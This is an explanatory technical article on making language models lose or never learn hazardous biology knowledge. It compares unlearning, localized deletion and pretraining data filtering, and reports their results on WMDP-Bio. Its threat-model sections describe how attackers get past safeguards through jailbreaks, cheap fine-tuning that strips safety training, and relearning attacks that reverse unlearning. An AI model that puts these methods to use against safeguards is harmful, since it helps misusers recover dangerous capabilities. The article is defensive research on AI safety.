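# Removing hazardous knowledge from language models: unlearning, localized deletion and data filtering under API access and open-weight release

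## Two ways of releasing a model, and what an attacker can do in each

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights (or parameters), which are numbers, often billions of them, that the developer sets by training. The longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model processes a vast collection of text, mostly from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure lowers the loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. A model can reach a low loss on virology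 papers largely because it has absorbed much of what they contain. Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on a finished model with far less text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones, and customers use it to adapt a model to tasks such as legal drafting or writing medical notes.

The large collections of text used to train language models include material on pathogens, toxins and computer intrusion that could help someone do great harm. Training a model to refuse leaves that knowledge in the weights, and users keep finding prompts (jailbreaks) that get around the refusal. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the knowledge from the model or prevent the model from learning it. Whether they have succeeded depends on who is trying to recover the knowledge and with what tools, which depends largely on how the developer released the model.

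### Hosted access and open-weight release

Under hosted access, also called API access after the application programming interface through which other software sends its requests, the weights stay secret on the provider's servers. The provider can run every request and answer through separate filters, watch for patterns of misuse, vet customers and close accounts. It can also alter or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with OpenAI's release of the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Users were downloading those weights from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and the company had no way to recall them.

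Open-weight release means publishing the weights, so that anyone can copy, run and alter them. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out any filter that came with it, and needs no account that the provider could monitor or close. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open models with their safeguards removed, makes clear, access rules cannot be enforced in this setting. Hosting sites can take a model down, which is a real obstacle to casual misusers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. A determined misuser needs only one surviving copy. A developer who discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

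The same review lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are free of any restriction. Hosted access covers a chat application, a programming interface, and a service that lets customers fine-tune the model without seeing its weights. The decisive step is letting people download the weights.

Developers have good reasons to release a model's weights. Open weights let outsiders study the model and test it for faults, let hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let people adapt the model to languages that the large companies neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open models are less than a year behind closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous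 capability, an open model may well have it before long.

### Five attacker positions

What an attacker can try falls into five positions, in rough order of the access and resources they require.

1. **Prompts only.** The attacker sends requests to a hosted model and reads the answers. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does filling the prompt with worked examples of the kind of answer wanted. The provider can see every attempt.

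2. **Hazardous text supplied with the question.** The attacker pastes a paper into the prompt, or lets the model fetch one with a search tool. The model then needs no prior knowledge of the subject, only the ability to read. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built an open-book test for this case: 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each of which the model can answer from a scientific abstract printed alongside. They add that a model probably gives such an attacker limited help, since a person with the same search tool could read the text directly. How much a model that is ignorant of a field loses when it has to search for everything is something that, to the knowledge of Casper and colleagues, nobody has directly tested in large models.

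3. **Fine-tuning through the provider's own service.** The attacker uploads training examples and gets the use of an altered model, while the weights remain on the provider's servers. Researchers have removed a closed model's protections in this way, in an experiment cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The provider can inspect the uploaded examples and cancel the service, although reliable detection of disguised harmful examples is still an open problem.

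4. **The weights, with little data and compute.** The attacker has the file and can change it at will, but has no substantial collection of text on the hazardous subject, and perhaps only a few examples or text on something else entirely. This can be enough to undo refusal training. One team cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of compute.

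5. **The weights and a large corpus on the subject.** The attacker can teach the model the subject, whether or not it ever knew it. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this position with up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors.

Anyone in position 4 or 5 can also do everything in positions 1 and 2, without being monitored. Positions 4 and 5 differ mostly in the data the attacker has. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly manage several thousand, and they expect good text to be the scarcer resource. The datasets and tests for their own experiments cost more than $200,000 to make. A corpus on real weapons might be even harder to assemble, because few people have the expertise. Casper and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same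 researchers, are less sure that the need for data holds attackers back. They point out that thousands of steps of tampering may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Positions 4 and 5 also apply to a hosted model if someone steals its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but it cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The provider's filters and account checks stay on its servers, so the only protection left against a thief is what the developer has built into the weights or kept out of them.

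### Three families of techniques

Post-training unlearning trains a finished model further so that it performs badly on a chosen subject and as well as before on everything else. The best-known method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal processing of text on that subject. It is unclear whether post-training unlearning removes the knowledge or only stops the model from expressing it.

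In localize-then-delete, the developer steers what the model learns about the hazardous subject into a marked portion of the weights during training, then sets that portion to zero afterwards. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a recent version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), meant to handle hazardous documents that nobody has labelled.

Pretraining filtering removes documents, or single tokens, about a hazardous subject before the model trains on them. The developer has to decide in advance what counts as hazardous and find it among hundreds of millions of documents. Some methods add a second step to filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), for example, trains the model against part of the removed text during pretraining.

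EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the O'Brien experiments by the non-profit laboratory that led them, ties the choice of technique to how the model is released. On this view, safeguards that suppress knowledge the model has already learned, such as refusal training and input filters, could plausibly work only if users can reach the model solely through interfaces the developer monitors.

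### Measuring removal with questions

The usual test is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions on six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and expanding access to such techniques. The questions cover facts that are closely related to dangerous work but not dangerous themselves. A high score does not mean that a model could guide someone through building a weapon, which may also require reading images, using tools and carrying out long tasks.

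Many of the questions can be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and that three large models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options. One of the three had a reported knowledge cutoff before the benchmark appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. This is a serious defect for research on removal, because a model that has lost every fact about virology may still score in the forties by recognising what correct answers tend to look like, and so seem to have kept a good part of its knowledge.

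The same team therefore made two stricter subsets. WMDP-Bio Robust leaves out the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without seeing the question, and keeps the other 868. Questions that only two of the three models guessed correctly stay in, so some clues remain. WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze never shows the model the options together. The tester pairs the question with each answer in turn, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrected for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The rest make no sense without the full list of options, for instance because one option is "both A and D".

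Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, scores 72% on the full set but 65% on the Robust subset and 46% on the Cloze subset. The unfiltered baseline that O'Brien and colleagues trained scores 53%, 43% and 36%. They also checked whether filtering had lowered scores only because the filtered model had less practice with the question format. They trained both models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which raised each model's score on the Robust subset by about two percentage points and left the gap between them nearly unchanged.

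### Measuring removal with loss and with the recovery budget

Small experimental models often score near chance on exams regardless of what they have learned, so researchers instead measure their loss on text held out from training. Loss should rise on the forget data (text on the subject to be removed) and stay the same on the retain data (text on everything the model should keep), because a rise in both means the technique has only made the model worse overall.

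A model can have a high loss on forget data and still retain most of what it learned, because the high loss may come from assigning extremely low probabilities to certain words. Glarou and Jaggi trained two versions of a 224-million-parameter model against medical text, varying whether the training algorithm kept one running record of its past adjustments or two separate ones. Loss on medical text was 25.2 higher than an ordinary model's with the shared record and 8.1 higher with separate records. The shared-record version was nevertheless easier to restore, and nearly all of its extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

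The recovery budget is the number of fine-tuning steps or tokens needed to bring a model back to the level of one from which nothing was removed. In these terms, a safeguard's tamper resistance is the size of the recovery budget that someone with the weights needs to overcome it. To measure the budget in tokens, a researcher trains a reference model on unfiltered text and records its loss on the subject, then fine-tunes the treated model on text about that subject and counts the tokens until its loss matches. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, which have about one billion parameters, a model treated only by filtering its pretraining data caught up after 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. A model that had also been trained against medical text needed 2.09 million, about twenty times as many. Even the larger figure is only 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining.

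Token budgets are hard to compare across experiments. Shilov and colleagues, who removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, report that an attacker needs 13 million tokens against RMU, 85 million against a weak filter, and 92 million against either a strict filter or SGTM. Against filtering alone, the attacker needs 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study and at least 85 million in Shilov's. The two studies differ in subject, corpus, filter and model size. They also differ in the attack, since Glarou and Jaggi chose, for each model, the fine-tuning settings that reached the mark with the fewest tokens. The ratios within each study are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

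O'Brien and colleagues instead fix the attack at 10,000 steps and measure how much hazardous knowledge the model has regained by the end. Both methods give a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since an untried attack might work better. EleutherAI therefore claims resistance to tampering rather than robustness, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. Casper and colleagues believe that enough data and training can undo any safeguard, and that developers can at most make the work laborious.

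### Proxy domains

Almost none of these experiments involves truly hazardous knowledge. Researchers use a proxy domain, a harmless or less harmful subject that stands in for it. Shilov and colleagues use biology, Glarou and Jaggi use medicine, and O'Brien and colleagues use the borderline biology of WMDP-Bio. Proxies are safer, since a team can publish its results and much of its data without giving anyone instructions for causing harm. They are also practical to study. Even a small model learns a measurable amount of medicine, for example, and medicine is closely related to biology, so an experimenter can test whether removing medical knowledge damages knowledge of biology.

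Success on a proxy does not establish success on actual hazardous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi give this caution about their own results, which come from models far smaller than those in commercial use. Medicine and biology are also broad subjects, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to limit capabilities better across broad domains than in narrower behaviours. A hazardous capability may depend on something much narrower than a whole science. A proxy probably also makes the attacker's task look easier in one respect, because medical papers are plentiful and position 5 is therefore easy to simulate. O'Brien and colleagues note that the relation between the effort of compiling a truly hazardous corpus and the effect of fine-tuning on it is still poorly understood.

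## How the three families of techniques work

Suppose a developer's pretraining data includes a journal article on how coronaviruses enter human cells. Filtering happens before the model trains on the article, localize-then-delete works mainly during that training, and post-training unlearning happens after pretraining ends.

In a training step, the model splits the text into tokens and turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately using a wide row of artificial neurons. A layer's output vectors are called its activations. The 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues have 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. The model uses the last layer's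 activations to compute a probability for every possible next token.

This run from text to probabilities is the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works back through the layers from the loss to calculate the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The algorithm then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A developer can intervene by changing the text, the quantity the algorithm minimizes, or which weights it may move.

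### Post-training unlearning: objectives on the output

In unlearning, the model is pretrained on the coronavirus article along with everything else. Recipes and court judgments change the same weights, and training does not record which text caused which change, so the developer cannot simply subtract the article's contribution. Unlearning instead uses an objective that usually has two parts, one for the forget data and one for the retain data.

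Gradient ascent is the most direct way to spoil performance. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as reversing the direction of the gradient, so that training maximizes the loss on the forget data. Ordinary training replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient and η is a small step size, while gradient ascent replaces them with θ + η∇L. Given the first half of a sentence from the article, the model becomes steadily less likely to complete it correctly. Because −log p has no upper limit, the algorithm can keep lowering the probability of the right word long after the model has stopped being useful on the subject, and every further step risks damaging weights that other subjects share.

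Entropy maximization gives the training a finite target. The entropy of a prediction is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to it. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally probable. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that maximum is log 50,000, or about 10.8. The developer trains the model to maximize H on the forget data while it continues to predict the retain data normally. At the optimum, the model treats every continuation of the article as equally likely, and its loss is 10.8 whatever the next word turns out to be. A model that has undergone gradient ascent can have a much higher loss than that, because it is confidently wrong instead of undecided.

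### Post-training unlearning: objectives on the activations

Both of these objectives concern the probabilities that come out of the model. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts methods of this kind with RMU, which changes the activations partway through the network. RMU minimizes

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

averaged over tokens. Here x_f is forget text, x_r is retain text, h is the activation at one chosen layer of the model under training, and h₀ is the activation at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u has a random direction and a length of one. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies, its entries come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the developer fixes it before training. The constant c sets how far out the target lies, and α sets how much weight the retain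 data gets. The first term pulls every activation from the coronavirus article towards the single point c·u, and the second holds activations on other text where they were.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) splits the forget term, which is the average squared distance from the activations to a target, into the squared distance from their mean to the target plus their average squared distance from that mean. Minimizing the sum therefore moves the activations to the target and also pulls them together. Later layers then receive nearly the same vector whether the sentence was about spike proteins or cell cultures, so they have little information about its content. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show mathematically that this steering lowers the model's confidence in its tokens, which leads it to give wrong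 or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well at the middle or later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed constant c with a multiple of the size of the original activation, and works at most layers.

A random target is appealing partly because it has no meaning, so the developer does not need to know what ignorance of virology looks like inside the network. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also describes a method that tries to specify what that ignorance looks like, called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT runs the original model on the prompt "You are a novice at" some topic, such as bioterrorism, and on the same prompt with "an expert" in place of "a novice". Subtracting the second activation from the first gives a direction that should lead from expertise to inexperience. CUT then shifts each token's activation on forget text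 from its own starting point by the same displacement along that direction.

Li and colleagues found that with CUT it was enough to compute the objective at one layer and train only that layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to treat a 34-billion-parameter model. Their forget data for biology were papers they had used to write the benchmark's questions, taken from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. For retain data, they collected papers on harmless biology but got better results with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because retain text that resembled the forget text retaught the model some of the lost material. With Wikitext, however, nothing in the objective distinguishes dangerous virology from introductory virology.

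Circuit breaking uses a different target for each token. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed it to interrupt harmful answers of any kind, and treat RMU as an earlier member of the same family. They considered a random direction neither necessary nor the best choice, and found that the constant c needed a lot of tuning. Their preferred objective makes each activation on forget text orthogonal, or at right angles, to the activation that the original model produced for the same text:

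L = a·max(0, cos(h(x_f), h₀(x_f))) + b·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. In two dimensions, if the original activation was (3, 4), then (4, −3) and (−8, 6) both satisfy the objective, whereas RMU would send this activation and every other to one fixed point. The maximum with zero stops training once the vectors are orthogonal. Without it, the algorithm would continue towards (−3, −4), which carries the same information as the original with its sign reversed. At the start of training, the coefficient a has its full value and the coefficient b is zero, so the first steps only disrupt. By the last step the two are equal.

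The forget data must trigger the activations that the developer wants to disrupt. If a model already refuses dangerous requests, a request followed by a refusal produces the activations of a refusal instead. Zou and colleagues therefore delete the request and train on the harmful answer alone. The coronavirus article does not have this problem because it is plain text with no request. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to biology, they kept the original weights fixed and trained low-rank adapters at six layers spread through the network. Each adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product adds a correction to an existing weight matrix.

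Latent adversarial training, which simulates an attacker inside the network, can be added to objectives of this kind. At each training step, an inner loop searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the unwanted behaviour appear, for instance a correct answer about viral entry. An outer loop then adjusts the weights θ so that the behaviour does not appear even with δ in place. Formally, training minimizes over θ the maximum over δ of L(θ, δ), where L is larger the more strongly the behaviour appears. O'Brien and colleagues combined this with circuit breaking, using simulated attackers at the same six layers and four inner steps for every outer one. They note that Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) uses much the same algorithm and differs mainly in how it represents the attacker, but they left it out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run.

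All these objectives specify how the model should process or continue the forget text, but none measures what the weights still encode. Training can therefore satisfy them without erasing the knowledge, by rearranging activations in a way that further training easily reverses. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that this happens with RMU, which shifts activations largely along the few directions in which they vary most, where changes are easy to undo.

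### Filtering whole documents

Data filtering screens out hazardous articles before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. A fast keyword search flags articles, and a slower classifier then checks only those.

The researchers compiled the keyword list from 15,231 papers that biosecurity experts had marked as closely related to hazardous work. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms that rarely occur in general text, then went through the list again to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers compared how often each term occurred in the marked papers and in papers on general biology, and dropped those that were common throughout biology. The final list has 6,178 terms, from "coronaviruses" and "viral assembly" to less specific ones such as "bioinformatics" and "biotypes".

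A document passes if it contains fewer than two of the terms. Of about 410 million documents in the main pretraining collection, 91.58% passed at this stage and needed no further review. The article on coronaviruses would be among the other 8.42%, roughly 35 million documents.

The second stage uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed for classifying text. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents, including web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. The expert labels covered only scientific papers, but hazardous facts might also appear in a lecture transcript or an exam, so the team had another Llama model rewrite papers in those forms. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a low threshold means the developer would rather lose a good deal of harmless text than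 let hazardous text through.

The classifier makes the filter more lenient because it keeps documents that the keyword search alone would discard. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion in a final phase called annealing, which had a larger share of scientific papers and worked instructions. Their "strong filter" uses only the keyword search in both phases and removes every document with two or more listed terms. Their "weak filter" does the same for the web text but adds the classifier during annealing. In that phase, the strong filter removed 9.36% of the documents and the weak filter 4.96%. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered baseline, which required repeating some of the remaining text.

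Running both stages over all the text, including preparing the classifier's examples, adds 0.83% to the computation needed for training. Rewriting papers accounts for about half of that increase, and running the finished classifier over the documents adds about 0.25% to the training computation. Widening the filter later takes far more computation because the developer has to pretrain again, which took about 15,600 processor-hours for one of these fairly small models.

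On a test set that included labelled web pages, the keyword search flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. More than a third of the test set was hazardous, far more than one would expect on the web, so false alarms were probably even more common in the real collection. The team did not measure accuracy there, since labelling enough of it would have been a large task, but they looked at samples of what the weak filter had removed from the annealing data. Many were biomedical and virology papers, as intended. Others included a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about disguising compiled code.

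### Filtering tokens

The basketball entry shows the drawback of working with whole documents. A document filter must keep or remove the entire text, and even a real virology paper contains statistics, descriptions of laboratory equipment and ordinary scientific English that a developer may want to keep. Conversely, a model can learn from a short passage in a document that is mostly about something else. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a reason for filtering individual tokens.

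Their method, which they tested on medicine, keeps the document and withholds the training signal from the sensitive words. The loss on a document becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the classifier has marked that token and 1 otherwise. The model gets no reward for predicting a marked token. In the milder version, called loss masking, the marked words remain visible as context for the words that follow. A sentence about a virus then still makes sense, but the model has to process the sensitive words to predict the rest, and may form some useful internal representation of them on the way. The stricter version, removal, also replaces each marked token with a placeholder. The coronavirus article becomes a text with holes in it, harder to follow and almost empty of virology.

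Token filtering depends on labels for individual words, which are rarely available. Rathi and Radford obtained them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active on any token, and many of them correspond to a recognisable topic. The researchers took a published autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had one Claude model describe each feature and another sort the descriptions, and identified 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were far above their average level. Then they extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one of the features was active, and repeated this until no labels changed. This extension captures the whole phrase "insert the catheter", even though only the last word is plainly medical.

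Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining collection would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier must use the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security. They built it on a pair of small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and trained the pair on a mixture that was half PubMed. On educational web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one based on the larger ModernBERT. F1 combines precision and the share of medical tokens caught.

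The researchers compared the two kinds of filter by training 521-million-parameter models on text from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on papers in biology, a neighbouring subject, than models trained with the coarser filter. This is good evidence that finer filtering removes less related knowledge. In hazardous biology, however, the sensitive fact may lie in how a paper's harmless-looking sentences fit together, and the experiment provides little evidence about that case because its classifier marks medical vocabulary.

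### Gradient routing

Both kinds of filter act on a label and discard the text. Gradient routing uses the label to decide which weights may learn from the text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, modify the backward pass and leave the forward pass as it was. In ordinary training, the signal G(v) that reaches a unit v in the network is the sum of the signals from all the units u that v feeds into, each multiplied by the effect of v on u. Gradient routing adds a factor α to each connection:

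G(v) = Σ α(v,u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

The factors depend on the text. If they all equal 1, training proceeds as usual. A factor of 0 blocks the signal, so the weights behind that connection learn nothing through it from that document, although they still help process the document.

Cloud and colleagues call their main application to language models Expand, Route, Ablate. They first add extra neurons to certain layers, then train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forget data, they reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, which amounts to gradient ascent on those neurons. The extra neurons learn from the same tokens at the normal rate. After training, the researchers delete the extra neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on retain data to repair the damage. Their first test removed stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter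 model of children's fiction.

A developer with labels good enough for routing could also use them to filter the data. Cloud and colleagues' reason for routing instead is an effect they call absorption. Once part of a network has begun to specialise in a subject, what the model learns from related, unlabelled material tends to end up there too, whereas a filter has no effect on a document it fails to recognise. In one experiment, they trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the token "California", so that in the middle layers the signal for predicting it could reach just one number in each activation vector. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

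### Selective Gradient Masking step by step

SGTM, Shilov and colleagues' version of gradient routing, reserves certain attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget subject and leaves the other weights for everything else. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. A classifier sorts the training text into forget data, retain data, and unlabelled data that it can't classify confidently, and training handles each kind differently.

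| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget data | All weights take part | The algorithm computes the full gradient, then sets it to zero for the general weights | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled data | All weights take part | Normal | All |
| Retain data | The reserved weights count as zero | Normal | General weights only |

If the classifier labels the coronavirus article as hazardous with high confidence, the whole model processes it but training on it updates only the reserved weights. If a blog post reports the same findings but the classification is uncertain, the post stays unlabelled and training on it may change any weight. Shilov and colleagues measured gradient sizes and found that unlabelled forget text still mostly changed the reserved weights, as expected from absorption.

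During training on retain data, the model has to work without the reserved weights, so its general abilities cannot come to depend on them. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero. The extra constraints slow general learning somewhat. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, SGTM needed about 6% more computation to reach the same loss on general knowledge.

SGTM differs from the earlier method mainly in where it blocks the signal. Cloud and colleagues block it at the activations, which alters the signal reaching everything further back, including weights that should learn from the document normally. In their version, the matrix that carries the MLP's result back into the main stream of activations can also still learn from forget data. SGTM lets the signal run all the way back and discards the unwanted part just before the weights change.

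### GRAM and its added modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, introduced, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer has a large core MLP and a smaller module for every restricted subject. The output of the layer is

h′ = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

where h is the input, E₁ is the core MLP, E₂ to Eₙ are the modules, and each m is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). The core is always on. Developers of other modular networks often let the model learn which module should handle which token, but in GRAM the label of the training text decides.

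Three settings control how strictly the subjects stay apart. The core and the virology module process each batch of virology papers together. The algorithm always updates the module, but updates the core (the attention heads and all other weights outside the modules) only with probability p_as. A higher p_as makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but puts more virology knowledge in the core. On each batch of general text, the algorithm always updates the core, and with probability p_cr it also switches on and trains one module chosen at random. This trains the core to work both with and without modules, although too high a p_cr causes interference. The third setting, p_af, determines how often the algorithm draws text from each restricted subject.

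In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The virology text came from Europe PMC, a repository of life-science papers. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core. The researchers set p_as to 0.5 and p_cr to 0.2, and they set p_af to 3 to repeat the virology text because there was little of it.

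GRAM is mainly meant for serving different users from one hosted model. A provider could switch the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. Filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of subjects, so the five combinations that Roland and colleagues tested would need five runs instead of the one that GRAM needs.

### Looking for the knowledge in a finished model

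With gradient routing, researchers choose where a model will store knowledge before the model learns it. Others have tried to locate knowledge in models after ordinary training, which does nothing to encourage a network to keep virology in one place. Cloud and colleagues doubt that knowledge can be located precisely this way. They cite a study in which models relearned a concept very quickly after researchers pruned the neurons associated with it, and suggest that the right neurons were hard to identify.

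Sparse autoencoders offer one way to search. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a procedure by Farrell and colleagues that uses them to look for features active on hazardous biology papers and rarely active on harmless ones. Whenever such a feature activates, the procedure forces it to a negative value. Farrell and colleagues concluded that RMU still did better. *Don't Forget It!* proposes a modified version of the procedure that, in its own tests, preserves more harmless knowledge than either RMU or the original.

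Redirection for Erasing Memory, by Schoepf and colleagues (2025), is closer to gradient routing. As Shilov and colleagues describe it, the method adds new neurons to a trained model and moves the unwanted knowledge into them over repeated rounds, so that the developer can remove the knowledge by deleting those neurons. Like gradient routing, it tolerates incomplete labels. But the model's original weights have already learned the subject, so the method's success depends on moving that knowledge out of them, whereas SGTM tries to keep it out of the general weights from the start.

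### What remains in the released file

When a developer publishes an unlearned model, the weights have been trained on the coronavirus article and then corrected. The correction may be confined to a few layers, as in CUT, or to adapters. Users can leave out adapters that come as a separate file, so the developer has to merge them into the main weights before release. The correction also doesn't help if the original model is already public, as with the Llama and Mistral models that Zou and colleagues treated, because anyone can download the original instead.

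Some techniques that comparisons count as unlearning don't change the model's weights. One forces a sparse autoencoder's features to negative values while the model runs. Another, Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, alters suspicious requests before they reach the model. Anyone who has the weights can skip either step. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) therefore excludes Embedding-Corrupted Prompts from the definition of unlearning, despite the method's better scores. Both techniques could still be useful to a provider who runs the model on its own servers.

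If the filter caught every copy of the article, the filtered model's weights contain nothing learned from the article itself. They may still contain some of its findings, learned from a review or news report that the filter missed. They also contain general biology, and the model can still read whatever a user supplies. With DETER, the weights also reflect training against the subject.

After SGTM, the reserved heads and neurons contain only zeros, so whatever they learned is gone from the file. The general weights never learned from text that the classifier had labelled as hazardous, though unlabelled text could change them. With GRAM, switching a module off is enough on a provider's server, but before publishing the model the developer must delete the module's weights, or users can switch it back on. The core may also have learned some virology, because with p_as at 0.5, as in the experiment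 by Roland and colleagues, about half of the virology batches changed the core weights too. Those changes remain in the file after the module is deleted.

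## Tests that question the model without changing its weights

Users of a hosted model can question it, give it text and perhaps fine-tune it, but they never receive its weights. Against someone who can only send prompts, suppression may work as well as absence, because they can't use knowledge that no prompt can bring out. The tests in this section show how well suppression and absence hold up as prompts become more elaborate, and what happens when the prompt itself contains the missing knowledge.

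### Plain questions

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking on 6.9-billion-parameter models that share one architecture and training budget, so differences in their answers should come mainly from the safeguards. They tested the unfiltered baseline, the two filtered models, and two versions of the baseline with circuit breaking, one of which also had latent adversarial training. The table gives the filtering results for plain questions. Guessing would score 25% in the three WMDP-Bio columns. The last column averages scores on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

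| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Robust subset | Cloze subset | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 34% | 27% | 58% |

On the Cloze subset, both filtered models score within a point or two of chance, a gap that luck alone could easily produce on 1,076 questions. On the Robust subset, they score nine or ten points above chance. That subset still contains some clues, so the margin may reflect test-taking skill more than knowledge of virology. Yet even the easily guessed questions seem to draw on some knowledge of the subject. On the 405 questions that other models had answered from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the strongly filtered one 49%.

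Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse on the Cloze questions, and both reduced general ability by a similarly small amount. One possible reason is that a filtered model can still pick the multiple-choice option that sounds right, whereas circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any text about viruses, including the options.

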